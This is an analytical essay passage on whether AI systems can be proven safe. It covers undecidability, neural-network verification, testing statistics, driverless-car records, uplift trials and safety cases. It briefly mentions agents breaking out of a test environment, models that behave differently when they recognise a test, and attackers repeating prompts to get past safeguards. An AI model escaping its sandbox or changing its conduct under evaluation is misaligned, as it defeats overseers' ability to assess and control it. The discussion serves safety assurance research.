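This history is only weak evidence against the mathematical feasibility of guaranteed-safe AI. The programme changed direction because AI progressed quickly and political developments were unfavourable, and nobody had shown that a gatekeeper was impossible. The outcome is still discouraging for an authority considering whether to require proof. The best-funded effort to build what such a rule would require now works mostly on proofs about conventional software, and it has not produced a general-purpose AI system with a proof of safety.

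### Can a procedure decide whether a program does harm?

Some computer scientists think the original aim was never achievable. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021; preprint 2016) bases its argument on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

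Suppose a procedure, Harm(R, D), could always correctly determine whether running program R on input D would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could then write a program, which Alfonseca and colleagues call HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and then harms people if T stops. HaltHarm would harm people only if T stops, so applying Harm to it would reveal whether T stops. Turing showed that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so Harm cannot exist.

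Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose T checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds an exception. A perfect test for harm, applied to the corresponding HaltHarm program, would settle the conjecture. It would also settle every other mathematical question that can be turned into a search of this kind, so it would be very surprising if a safety regulator could have such a test.

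The proof is valid, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It shows that no single procedure gives the right answer for *all* programs, but individual programs can still be proven safe, as the cart's controller plainly can. An authority can also answer "not proven", which the Harm procedure cannot. If the developer must supply the proof, the authority can approve the systems that come with a valid one and refuse the rest. Because of undecidability, any such scheme must refuse some harmless programs. These false refusals hinder innovation but do not put the public at risk.

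Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligent machine could not be restricted like this, since it would use a fully general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because seL4 was written in C, a language in which people can also write HaltHarm. The point about the state of the world is better, because an AI agent may run code that nobody has seen before. Even then, developers may be able to limit what the code can do without predicting what it will compute. For example, if the kernel gives a program no access to the network, the program cannot send a message, whether or not it ever stops.

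The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made the more general point, in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), that the argument does not rule out practical work on the foundations of safety. Melo, Máximo and colleagues went further in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and described systems to which the impossibility result does not apply. They accept that no method can test every possible AI for good behaviour, but argue that a developer can start from a few components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties.

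Melo and colleagues' main example is a system built so that it always halts. An ordinary neural network always does, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If the input has L bits, one could in principle run the network on all 2^L inputs and check each output with a "judge", a program that accepts or rejects it. Whether the network ever produces a rejected output is therefore decidable, but checking every input is hopeless in practice. A message of 100 characters at eight bits each has 2^800 possible values, a number with 241 digits. They therefore suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default.

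The guarantee can fail when the network runs in a loop, as it does in an AI agent that acts, observes the result and acts again. The loop might never end, and a judge that examines one output at a time may miss the combined effect of several outputs. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the number of steps, or designing the agent so that it must eventually enter one of a few final states that specialists have examined.

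This answers the halting argument well, but it does not yet show that the system is safe, because a program can do great harm and still halt as required. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe halting as a property that makes other questions decidable, and they identify defining the judge as the main practical difficulty.

### How hard neural networks are to check

A question can be decidable and still take too long to answer. Many neural networks use a simple activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Each unit is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function, which a computer can check quickly. But a network with n units can have up to 2^n patterns.

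Guy Katz and his colleagues proved in 2017 that this difficulty is not merely a failure of ingenuity. Given a ReLU network and a simple requirement, deciding whether some permitted input breaks the requirement is NP-complete. That puts it among a large family of problems for which most computer scientists believe no method is fast in every case. The reason is that small groups of units can imitate logic. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each 0 for false or 1 for true, then

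y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 when none is. By combining many such groups, with a few more units to rule out values between 0 and 1, one can turn a hard logic puzzle into a question about a network. A method that checked every network quickly would also solve all of those puzzles quickly.

The result concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. The same researchers verified properties of networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU units, and therefore up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, but the researchers' software could rule out huge groups of patterns at once.

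Researchers now compare such tools in an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition, held in Lisbon, again compared tools on speed and the size of problem they could handle (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

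One of the largest networks in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The organisers first included it in 2022, and the best tools have proved some of the properties specified for it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many. The competition has also included transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, but only small ones with well under a million parameters.

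These networks are impressively large, but the tools prove rather modest things about them. A typical requirement is that the network give the same label to one particular picture even if each pixel changes by up to a tiny amount. This is useful to know about a camera in a car, but the proof covers only pictures almost identical to the chosen one, and it does not show that the original label was right. Nobody verifies that the network recognises every pedestrian, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a pedestrian.

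### The missing specification

The larger objection to proving that an AI system causes no incidents is that incidents must first be defined mathematically. The requirement concerns people and events outside the system, and a proof can cover them only if someone has described them in mathematical terms. Faster computers and better methods may make checking easier, but they will not provide this definition.

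Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They note that harm and causation are both hard to formalise, and use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm may depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could require only that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

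Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot will never encourage suicide. It could filter out a list of forbidden phrases and easily prove that none of them appears in a reply, but paraphrases would get through. Or it could train another neural network to score replies for such encouragement, and block every reply that scores above some threshold. It could easily prove that those replies are blocked, but the network will sometimes score a reply wrongly. The public wants no reader to come to harm because of a reply. To prove that, the developer would need a model of how every reader would respond, including a lonely teenager late at night.

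The difficulty arises with software as well as with human psychology. An AI agent might send ordinary, permitted queries to another company's database with an undiscovered bug that deletes records after a certain sequence of queries. To prove that the agent will never trigger the bug, its developer would need a model of the other company's software accurate enough to contain the bug. The developer would also need equally accurate models of every other system the agent might contact.

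Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Proving that a laboratory's DNA-making machine could never produce anything dangerous would require predicting what any sequence might do in a human body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes such biological modelling as "wildly past the state of the art". Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant, though this is probably the smallest of the problems. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics appears accurate enough for the conditions in which AI operates, but they concede that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

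Engineers in other fields face the same limitation. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods to check the design of part of the computer system that guided the Perseverance rover to its landing on Mars in 2021. These checks could rule out certain errors in that design, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely, because that also depended on the parachute, the rockets and the weather on Mars.

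Dalrymple and colleagues give two answers. One is that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to take over the world would need an accurate model of it, so if the danger is real, good models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a safety proof must cover everything the system might do, while an attacker only needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed. The AI's model might also be in a form that nobody else could read, and people would have access to it only after building the dangerous system.

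They also answer that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and a good reason to write such models, but it is less helpful to someone who wants "proven safe" to mean more than "safe if our assumptions hold".

### What a developer could still prove

Defenders can also settle for verifying narrow components rather than proving that a whole system is harmless. This is the most convincing reply, because this kind of verification already works. A developer could run an AI agent on a verified kernel and prove that the agent can reach the network only through one monitored channel. Such a proof might have helped against the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in 2026, if the weakness they used was in the verified part. Similarly, Dalrymple's preferred demonstration for ARIA was a verified firewall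 for the connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

But an agent can also do harm through the channels it needs for its work. If it is allowed to send email, it can send a fraudulent one, and the kernel will still be following its specification when it delivers the message. Verified components can close off some routes to an incident, but the developer needs other evidence for the rest.

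A more ambitious reply is to prove limits on the system's actions, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. This works where the system acts through a few measurable physical or financial quantities. An insulin pump can cap the hourly dose at a safe level, whatever the AI recommends. A bank can prove that an AI agent cannot spend more than £100 a day from a customer's account, which limits the direct loss even if nobody knows why the agent might go wrong. The approach is much less useful when the action is a paragraph of text, because the size of the harm has no fixed relation to any property of the words.

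Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human unpredictability by allowing the people in the world model to behave in any of a wide range of ways, and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This is sensible for a drone, which can keep far enough away from a pedestrian to be safe whichever way they step. But a chatbot that had to be safe for every possible reader could answer almost nothing, because somebody could misuse even a chemistry lesson, a map or a train timetable.

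The newest reply is to let AI write the proofs, which might remove much of the labour that was the main obstacle for seL4. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so people would not have to trust the AI that wrote it. Tegmark notes in his talk that a complete proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of code. Dalrymple adds that it is harder for an AI to cheat on a proof than on a set of tests, because a proof must cover all cases. ARIA's new projects test this idea directly, and it looks promising for conventional software.

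As proofs become easier to produce, however, the specification matters more. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for verified code that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. Code that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the AI can prove that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Ammann acknowledges that as proof scales up, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. A definition of sorting is quick to audit, but nobody yet has a definition of "causes no incident" to audit.

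Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for how far a proof can be trusted when its world model might be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in 10,000, a system that takes one step a second has a guaranteed probability of only about 37% of avoiding a violation for 10,000 steps, or just under three hours. The real probability may be much higher, since an error in the model need not lead to a violation. To guarantee 99% over the same period, ε would have to be about one in a million. A developer would have to establish that figure by comparing the model's predictions with what happens in the world, since proving more theorems about the model cannot establish it.

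## Statistical proof from testing

A developer that cannot use a system's design to prove it safe can still run the system many times and count how often it fails. Hinton meant this kind of evidence when he asked for "very good statistical evidence". It fits only the moderate reading of "proven safe", because tests can put an upper limit on a failure rate but cannot show that the rate is zero. The amount of testing needed depends mainly on how low that limit has to be.

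### How many tests a low failure rate requires

Let p be the failure rate that an authority wants to rule out. A developer runs n tests, each independent of the others and typical of real use, and sees no failures. If the true rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The authority wants that chance to be no more than 5%, so that a system this bad would seldom pass by luck. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

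n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, n is about 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time at one test a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 95 years |

A developer can shorten the 95 years by testing thousands of copies of a model at once. At one cent per test, 3 billion tests would cost $30 million, which is small next to Hinton's billion. But somebody also has to decide whether each reply was a failure, and at a minute per reply, that would take 25,000 people a full working year. In practice the developer would use another AI model as the grader. If the grader missed half of all failures at random, the developer would need twice as many tests, but if it always missed one kind of failure,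 no number of tests would reveal that kind.

A rate of one in a billion may also be too high. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each used the system ten times a week, a failure rate of one in a billion would still produce about 12 incidents a week, or more than 600 a year. Ruling out an average of even one incident a week would take about 36 billion failure-free tests, equal to three weeks of use. For any period, ruling out an average of one incident takes three times as many failure-free tests as there will be uses in that period. Testing can therefore support a limit on frequent, minor harms, but it can't show that a widely used system will go ten years without a catastrophe.

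The 95% in this calculation means that a system with a failure rate of exactly p would fail the test 95% of the time. It is not the probability that a system which passes is safe. A developer could exploit the 5% chance of passing by testing 20 versions of such a system and submitting only one that passed. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. To prevent this, the authority would have to see every test, including those of abandoned versions.

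A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A system with half the prohibited failure rate would complete 3/p tests without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a system would need a failure rate about 58 times lower than the limit. The authority could reduce these false rejections by allowing a few failures in a longer test, but allowing even one failure raises the number of tests required from about 3/p to 4.7/p.

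### Why engineers do not rely on testing alone

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago, because regulators wanted some flight software to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no other information should conclude after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it will run for at least another t hours is

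t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. For the same chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing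 would be enough. A chatbot that answers billions of questions a week receives inputs far too often to qualify.

Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times the average. A repair can also introduce a new fault, perhaps a worse one.

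A developer could instead point to its track record. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is about 92%, so the eleventh system has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Few AI developers could claim ten such successes, because nobody has shown that their earlier models met the standard.

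Redundancy can reduce the testing needed, but only if the parts fail independently. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 uses, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous answer gets through once in a million uses, and the developer could check each part with about 3,000 tests instead of testing the combination 3 million times. However, both 1993 papers report that separately written programs do not fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others. Imagine two checkers that each miss 10% of the hard cases and none of the easy ones, where 1% of cases are hard. Each checker misses one case in 1,000, so independence would imply that both miss one in a million. Instead, both miss 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many. The same inputs may well be hard for AI models trained on similar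 data.

Computing has become far cheaper since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers could now simulate very extensive tests. But they thought other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test equipment and the means of judging the answers could be trusted. The same doubt applies to the AI grader. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that people credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, which they had never proposed because the limit depends on the system and on what other evidence exists. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, recommends statistical testing but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

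If the evidence cannot support the required figure, Littlewood and Strigini say society can refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence, or openly set a less demanding requirement, at least for the first years of use. They regard the last option as a political decision about acceptable risk. An authority that demanded a failure rate of one in a billion from a chatbot and then accepted a few thousand tests would be making the same decision without admitting it.

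### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of trying to show through use that an AI system is safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far such cars would have to drive to show that they match the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula above gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show an injury rate below the human average.

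At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reported 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of September 2025. It also reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it publishes the data. Over this many miles, so large a difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

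The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the average human rate, there would be about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 25% chance of causing none. The national average is also a poor comparison, because it includes motorcycles and fast rural roads, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. The authority would also have to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did not contribute to the crash, but if the authority counted that death, the distance required would rise from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

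Waymo's record is still probably the strongest statistical case anyone has made for an AI system operating in public. But Waymo built that record mostly by running a taxi service. Kalra and Paddock had concluded that developers could not drive enough miles before release to prove their cars safe, and nothing since has contradicted them. If a strict rule had required such proof in advance, most of the evidence that now favours Waymo would not exist.

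### Where the formula fails for general-purpose systems

The formula works well for some AI products. A hospital can test a tumour-detection system on 3,000 stored scans of patients known to have had a tumour. If the scans resemble those of future patients and the system finds every tumour, the hospital can rule out a miss rate of one in 1,000. The number of tests is manageable, and doctors already know the right answers.

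The developer of a chatbot or AI agent does not know its operational profile, meaning the mix of situations and inputs it will meet in use. The system's failure rate depends on that mix. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 medical questions and never fails otherwise, its overall failure rate is one in a million when 1% of questions are medical and one in 100,000 when 10% are. A developer that tested with the first mix would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of ten if a health service then adopted the model and used it with the second.

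*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is more fundamental, because no benchmark of any size can be known to indicate how a model will behave in future. Physics lets us infer that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at 30, but there is no comparable theory for neural networks. In the paper's example, the makers of a talking toy test whether it refuses dangerous requests, but every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help". The toy may have learned to refuse only requests containing that word, and would then explain how to build a bomb to a child who left it out.

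That conclusion seems too strong. Pollsters don't need a theory of each voter's mind, because a random sample represents the population it came from. A random sample of last week's conversations would be a good guide to this week's, even if nobody understood the model. The toy's makers went wrong by writing the questions themselves. But before a new kind of product goes on sale, there are no real conversations to sample, so the objection by Stanovsky and colleagues is strongest when a rule requiring proof before release would apply.

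Tests of language models are often not independent either. A developer might take 1,000 prompts and have a model reword each one 1,000 times, making a million tests in total. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within it. If ρ is only 0.1, the million tests are equivalent to about 9,900 independent ones. They could rule out a failure rate of roughly one in 3,300, compared with one in 330,000 if all the tests were independent.

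Random tests are also weak evidence of how a system will hold up against people who are trying to make it fail. If only one prompt in a trillion gets past a model's safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker can search for it systematically and then post it online for everyone to use. An attacker can also repeat a prompt that works only 1% of the time, and 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. The overall failure rate then depends on how determined the attackers are, which the developer cannot sample in advance.

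Finally, the system has to stay the same. Developers update their models often, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that confidence in a repaired program seems to require running it for a long time again. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, in which case even a perfect sample of questions would produce misleading results.

### Getting more out of fewer tests

Developers cannot run trillions of tests, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that produced a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one if it were run a thousand times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, therefore estimate the probability that each test prompt will produce a dangerous answer, which gives much more information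 than a single pass or fail.

They then look at the worst prompts. If Q(n) is the probability of a dangerous answer that only one prompt in n exceeds, they find that −ln Q(n) often falls by a roughly constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if −ln Q were 16 for the worst prompt in 100 and 8 for the worst in 1,000, the pattern would give 4 for the worst in 10,000 and 2 for the worst in 100,000. The probability of a dangerous answer would therefore rise from about one in 9 million to one in 3,000, then to 2% and 14%. A developer that tested 1,000 prompts would probably see no dangerous answers, but would have a warning from this pattern that wide release would bring some.

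Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. However, across all their settings, the forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, so an authority could not treat them as upper limits. Their simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to 12 billion uses a week would mean extrapolating by a factor of 12 million. The researchers also assume that the test prompts come from the same mix as real ones and that users do not adapt their prompts to the model. The method is better suited to warning a developer not to release a model than to proving that the release would be safe.

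Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Peter Bishop and others developed from about 2011, reduces the amount of testing by counting what engineers already have reason to believe. An assessor need not describe those beliefs in full. It is enough to say, for example, "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than q", where q is below the limit p. The method then assumes the least favourable case that fits this statement: if the system is good, its rate is exactly q, and if it is bad, its rate is only just above p, where tests have most trouble detecting it. With initial confidence θ, the confidence that the rate is within the limit after n tests without a failure is at least

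θ(1 − q)ⁿ / [θ(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

If the limit is one in a million and q is one in 10 million, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the failure rate is below q needs about 830,000 tests to become 95% confident that it is below the limit. The table gives 3 million. But an assessor who starts out only 50% confident needs about 3.3 million. The saving comes entirely from the initial belief, and something other than testing has to justify that belief. For a small program with a partial mathematical proof, engineers may have good grounds for 90% confidence. It is hard to see what would justify the same confidence that a new chatbot encourages self-harm in fewer than one conversation in 10 million.

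The certification scheme proposed in *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) is the closest proposal to an actual approval procedure. The authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold. The developer then shows statistically that the system meets the limit, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. This sensibly separates the political choice of a limit from the technical work of measuring against it. Levy and Perl observe that none of the main AI regulations has set such a limit.

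The scheme estimates very low error rates from modest samples by extrapolating from the distribution of the network's scores. The tester takes a picture, such as one of a pedestrian, adds random glare or noise to it many times, and records each time how confident the network is in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If those scores follow a normal distribution, or the tester can transform them so that they do, the tester can calculate how often a wrong answer would score highest overall, even if that never happened in the sample. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

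The margin is a problem at very low failure rates. Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an emergency braking system that may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They say a developer can calculate the sample size in advance using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, but they don't give the number. For a margin of t at 99% confidence, the inequality requires ln(100)/(2t²) samples. If t is one in a billion, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, hundreds of millions of times the number needed under the rule for failure-free tests. The curve may also be too inaccurate. In one check on a language model, the estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures, which would be excellent for most purposes but is 1.7 million times the braking target.

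Levy and Perl acknowledge most of the limits. They did not run the braking example on a real system, and the certificate does not cover attackers or inputs outside the agreed range. They report that when language models are given prompts with random typing errors, the scores often fail the test for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. They list governing general-purpose models among the open problems. Their scheme might eventually suit a camera in a car, but the current proposals for approval mainly concern general-purpose models.

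### When a trial finds no difference

Counting failures makes little sense for a danger such as biological weapons, where a single success could be a catastrophe. Researchers instead measure uplift, which is how much a model improves people's ability to do a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment in a physical laboratory. In this randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters off.

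In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and a developer could wrongly report this as proof that its model gives novices no dangerous help.

The trial does not show that. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. But the group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, which suggests that the models helped somewhat.

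The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study was a superiority trial, which assumes that AI makes no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. A release rule based on this design would put the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous. It would also reward careless developers, because smaller trials are less likely to detect a difference.

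A developer that bears the burden of proof needs an equivalence test, or its one-sided version, a non-inferiority test. The authority sets the smallest increase that would matter, for example a success rate 1.5 times as high as without AI. The test assumes that the increase is at least that large unless the data rule it out, so the developer passes only if the whole confidence interval lies below 1.5. In this trial the interval extends to 2.62, so the developer would fail. A small trial now counts against the developer because it produces a wide interval.

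Such a test would have to be much larger. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI and the model makes no difference, the test would need about 1,070 people in each group, by a standard approximation, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 1.5-fold increase. That is 14 times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Ruling out only a doubling would take about 370 in each group. Easier tasks need fewer people. In the cell culture task, where 55% succeeded without AI, about 60 in each group would be enough to rule out a 1.5-fold increase. But growing cells is only one step towards making a virus, and the authority would have to judge how much an improvement at that step adds to the danger.

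The choice of 1.5 is also a judgement that cannot be derived from statistics. A 1.5-fold increase in success rate might be tolerable if ten people in the world were trying to make a dangerous virus, but probably not if 10,000 were. The result would also apply only to the models in the trial. Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025, and in those eight weeks OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, which the participants began to use.

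## Safety cases and the standard of proof

Someone has to explain how the evidence supports the conclusion that a system is safe enough to release, and what that evidence leaves out, because neither a theorem nor a test result can establish the conclusion on its own. In several dangerous industries, including nuclear power, a safety case provides this explanation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Premise 2 is easiest to defend in this sense, because the developer may leave some residual risk (the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place) as long as it can justify that risk.

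### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, as engineers do. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the model cannot carry out this attack". Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts, and an argument explains why those facts support the claim. A case must also state its context, including who will use the system and for what. Many engineers add a list of defeaters, which are objections that would invalidate the argument if correct.

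Suppose an AI system reads the messages that patients send to a group of clinics and marks each one urgent or routine. Nurses answer urgent messages within an hour and routine ones within two days. The clinics have 100,000 adult patients, and the authority will tolerate a risk of death from missed messages of 1 in 100,000 per patient per year, or one death a year in total. The developer argues that the system will stay within this limit because

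2,000 urgent messages × 1% missed × 1 death per 20 misses = 1 death a year.

The argument depends on three claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Objection that would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clinics receive at most 2,000 urgent messages a year | Records for the past three years | More patients may write instead of phoning once replies are faster |
| The system misses fewer than 1% of them | It found all 200 urgent messages in a test on old ones | The records may leave out the messages that are hardest to recognise |
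| At most one miss in 20 leads to a death | Doctors' review of past delays | Patients who trust the system may wait longer before seeking other help |

The claim about misses is the weakest step. The clinics know that an old message was urgent only if a nurse recognised it as urgent or the patient later turned up in hospital. If a man described his heart attack as indigestion and died at home, nobody may have connected his death with his message, in which case the test would not include it. Such messages would probably be the hardest for the system to identify. This objection removes the main reason for believing that the system misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages, though it doesn't show that the system misses more. The developer could answer it by comparing old messages with death records, but the case would have looked complete if nobody had thought of the objection.

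### Three legal standards

The authority has to choose two numbers: a limit on the risk, and how confident it must be that the risk is below that limit. Courts have long experience with the second choice. In most civil cases, a party has to prove its claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely true than not. American courts require clear and convincing evidence for some graver decisions, such as committing somebody to a psychiatric hospital. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges usually avoid attaching percentages to these standards, but when the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff surveyed American federal judges in the early 1980s, their answers averaged roughly 55%, 75% and 90%.

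The clinics' evidence would meet some of these standards and not others. If the authority accepts the other two claims and begins by treating every possible miss rate as equally likely, then after 200 urgent messages without a miss, its confidence that the rate is below 1% should be

1 − 0.99²⁰¹, or about 87%.

This level of confidence is enough for the balance of probabilities and for clear and convincing evidence, but not for proof beyond reasonable doubt, set at 90%. Another 29 messages without a miss would raise the confidence to 90%. A single miss among the original 200 would have reduced it to about 60%, which is enough only for the balance of probabilities.

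In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan showed how to derive a standard of proof from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let H be the net harm of a false approval, and B the net benefit lost through a false refusal. If the authority's confidence that the system is acceptable is c, approval does more good than harm on average when c × B is greater than (1 − c) × H, which means when

c > H / (H + B).

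If a false approval and a false refusal are equally bad, the authority should be more than 50% confident that a system is safe before approving it. The threshold rises to 90% if a false approval is nine times as bad as a false refusal, and to 99.9% if it is 999 times as bad. A single standard of proof would therefore suit few systems, because wrongly approving a message sorter does far less harm than wrongly approving a model that might help somebody make a virus.

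The formula also requires a comparison with what happens now. If nurses currently sort the messages and miss 2% of the urgent ones, two patients die each year. On the same assumptions as before, the authority should expect the AI system to miss about 0.5%, causing about one death every two years. Refusing the system because the evidence reached only 87% would therefore lead to about 1.5 more deaths a year on average, unless the test had left out the hard messages.

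### As low as reasonably practicable

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also asks whether the operator could reasonably do more. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable for most purposes, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, people may tolerate the risk in return for benefits, provided the operator keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE calls the numbers guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. The death rate in British construction, for example, was about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000.

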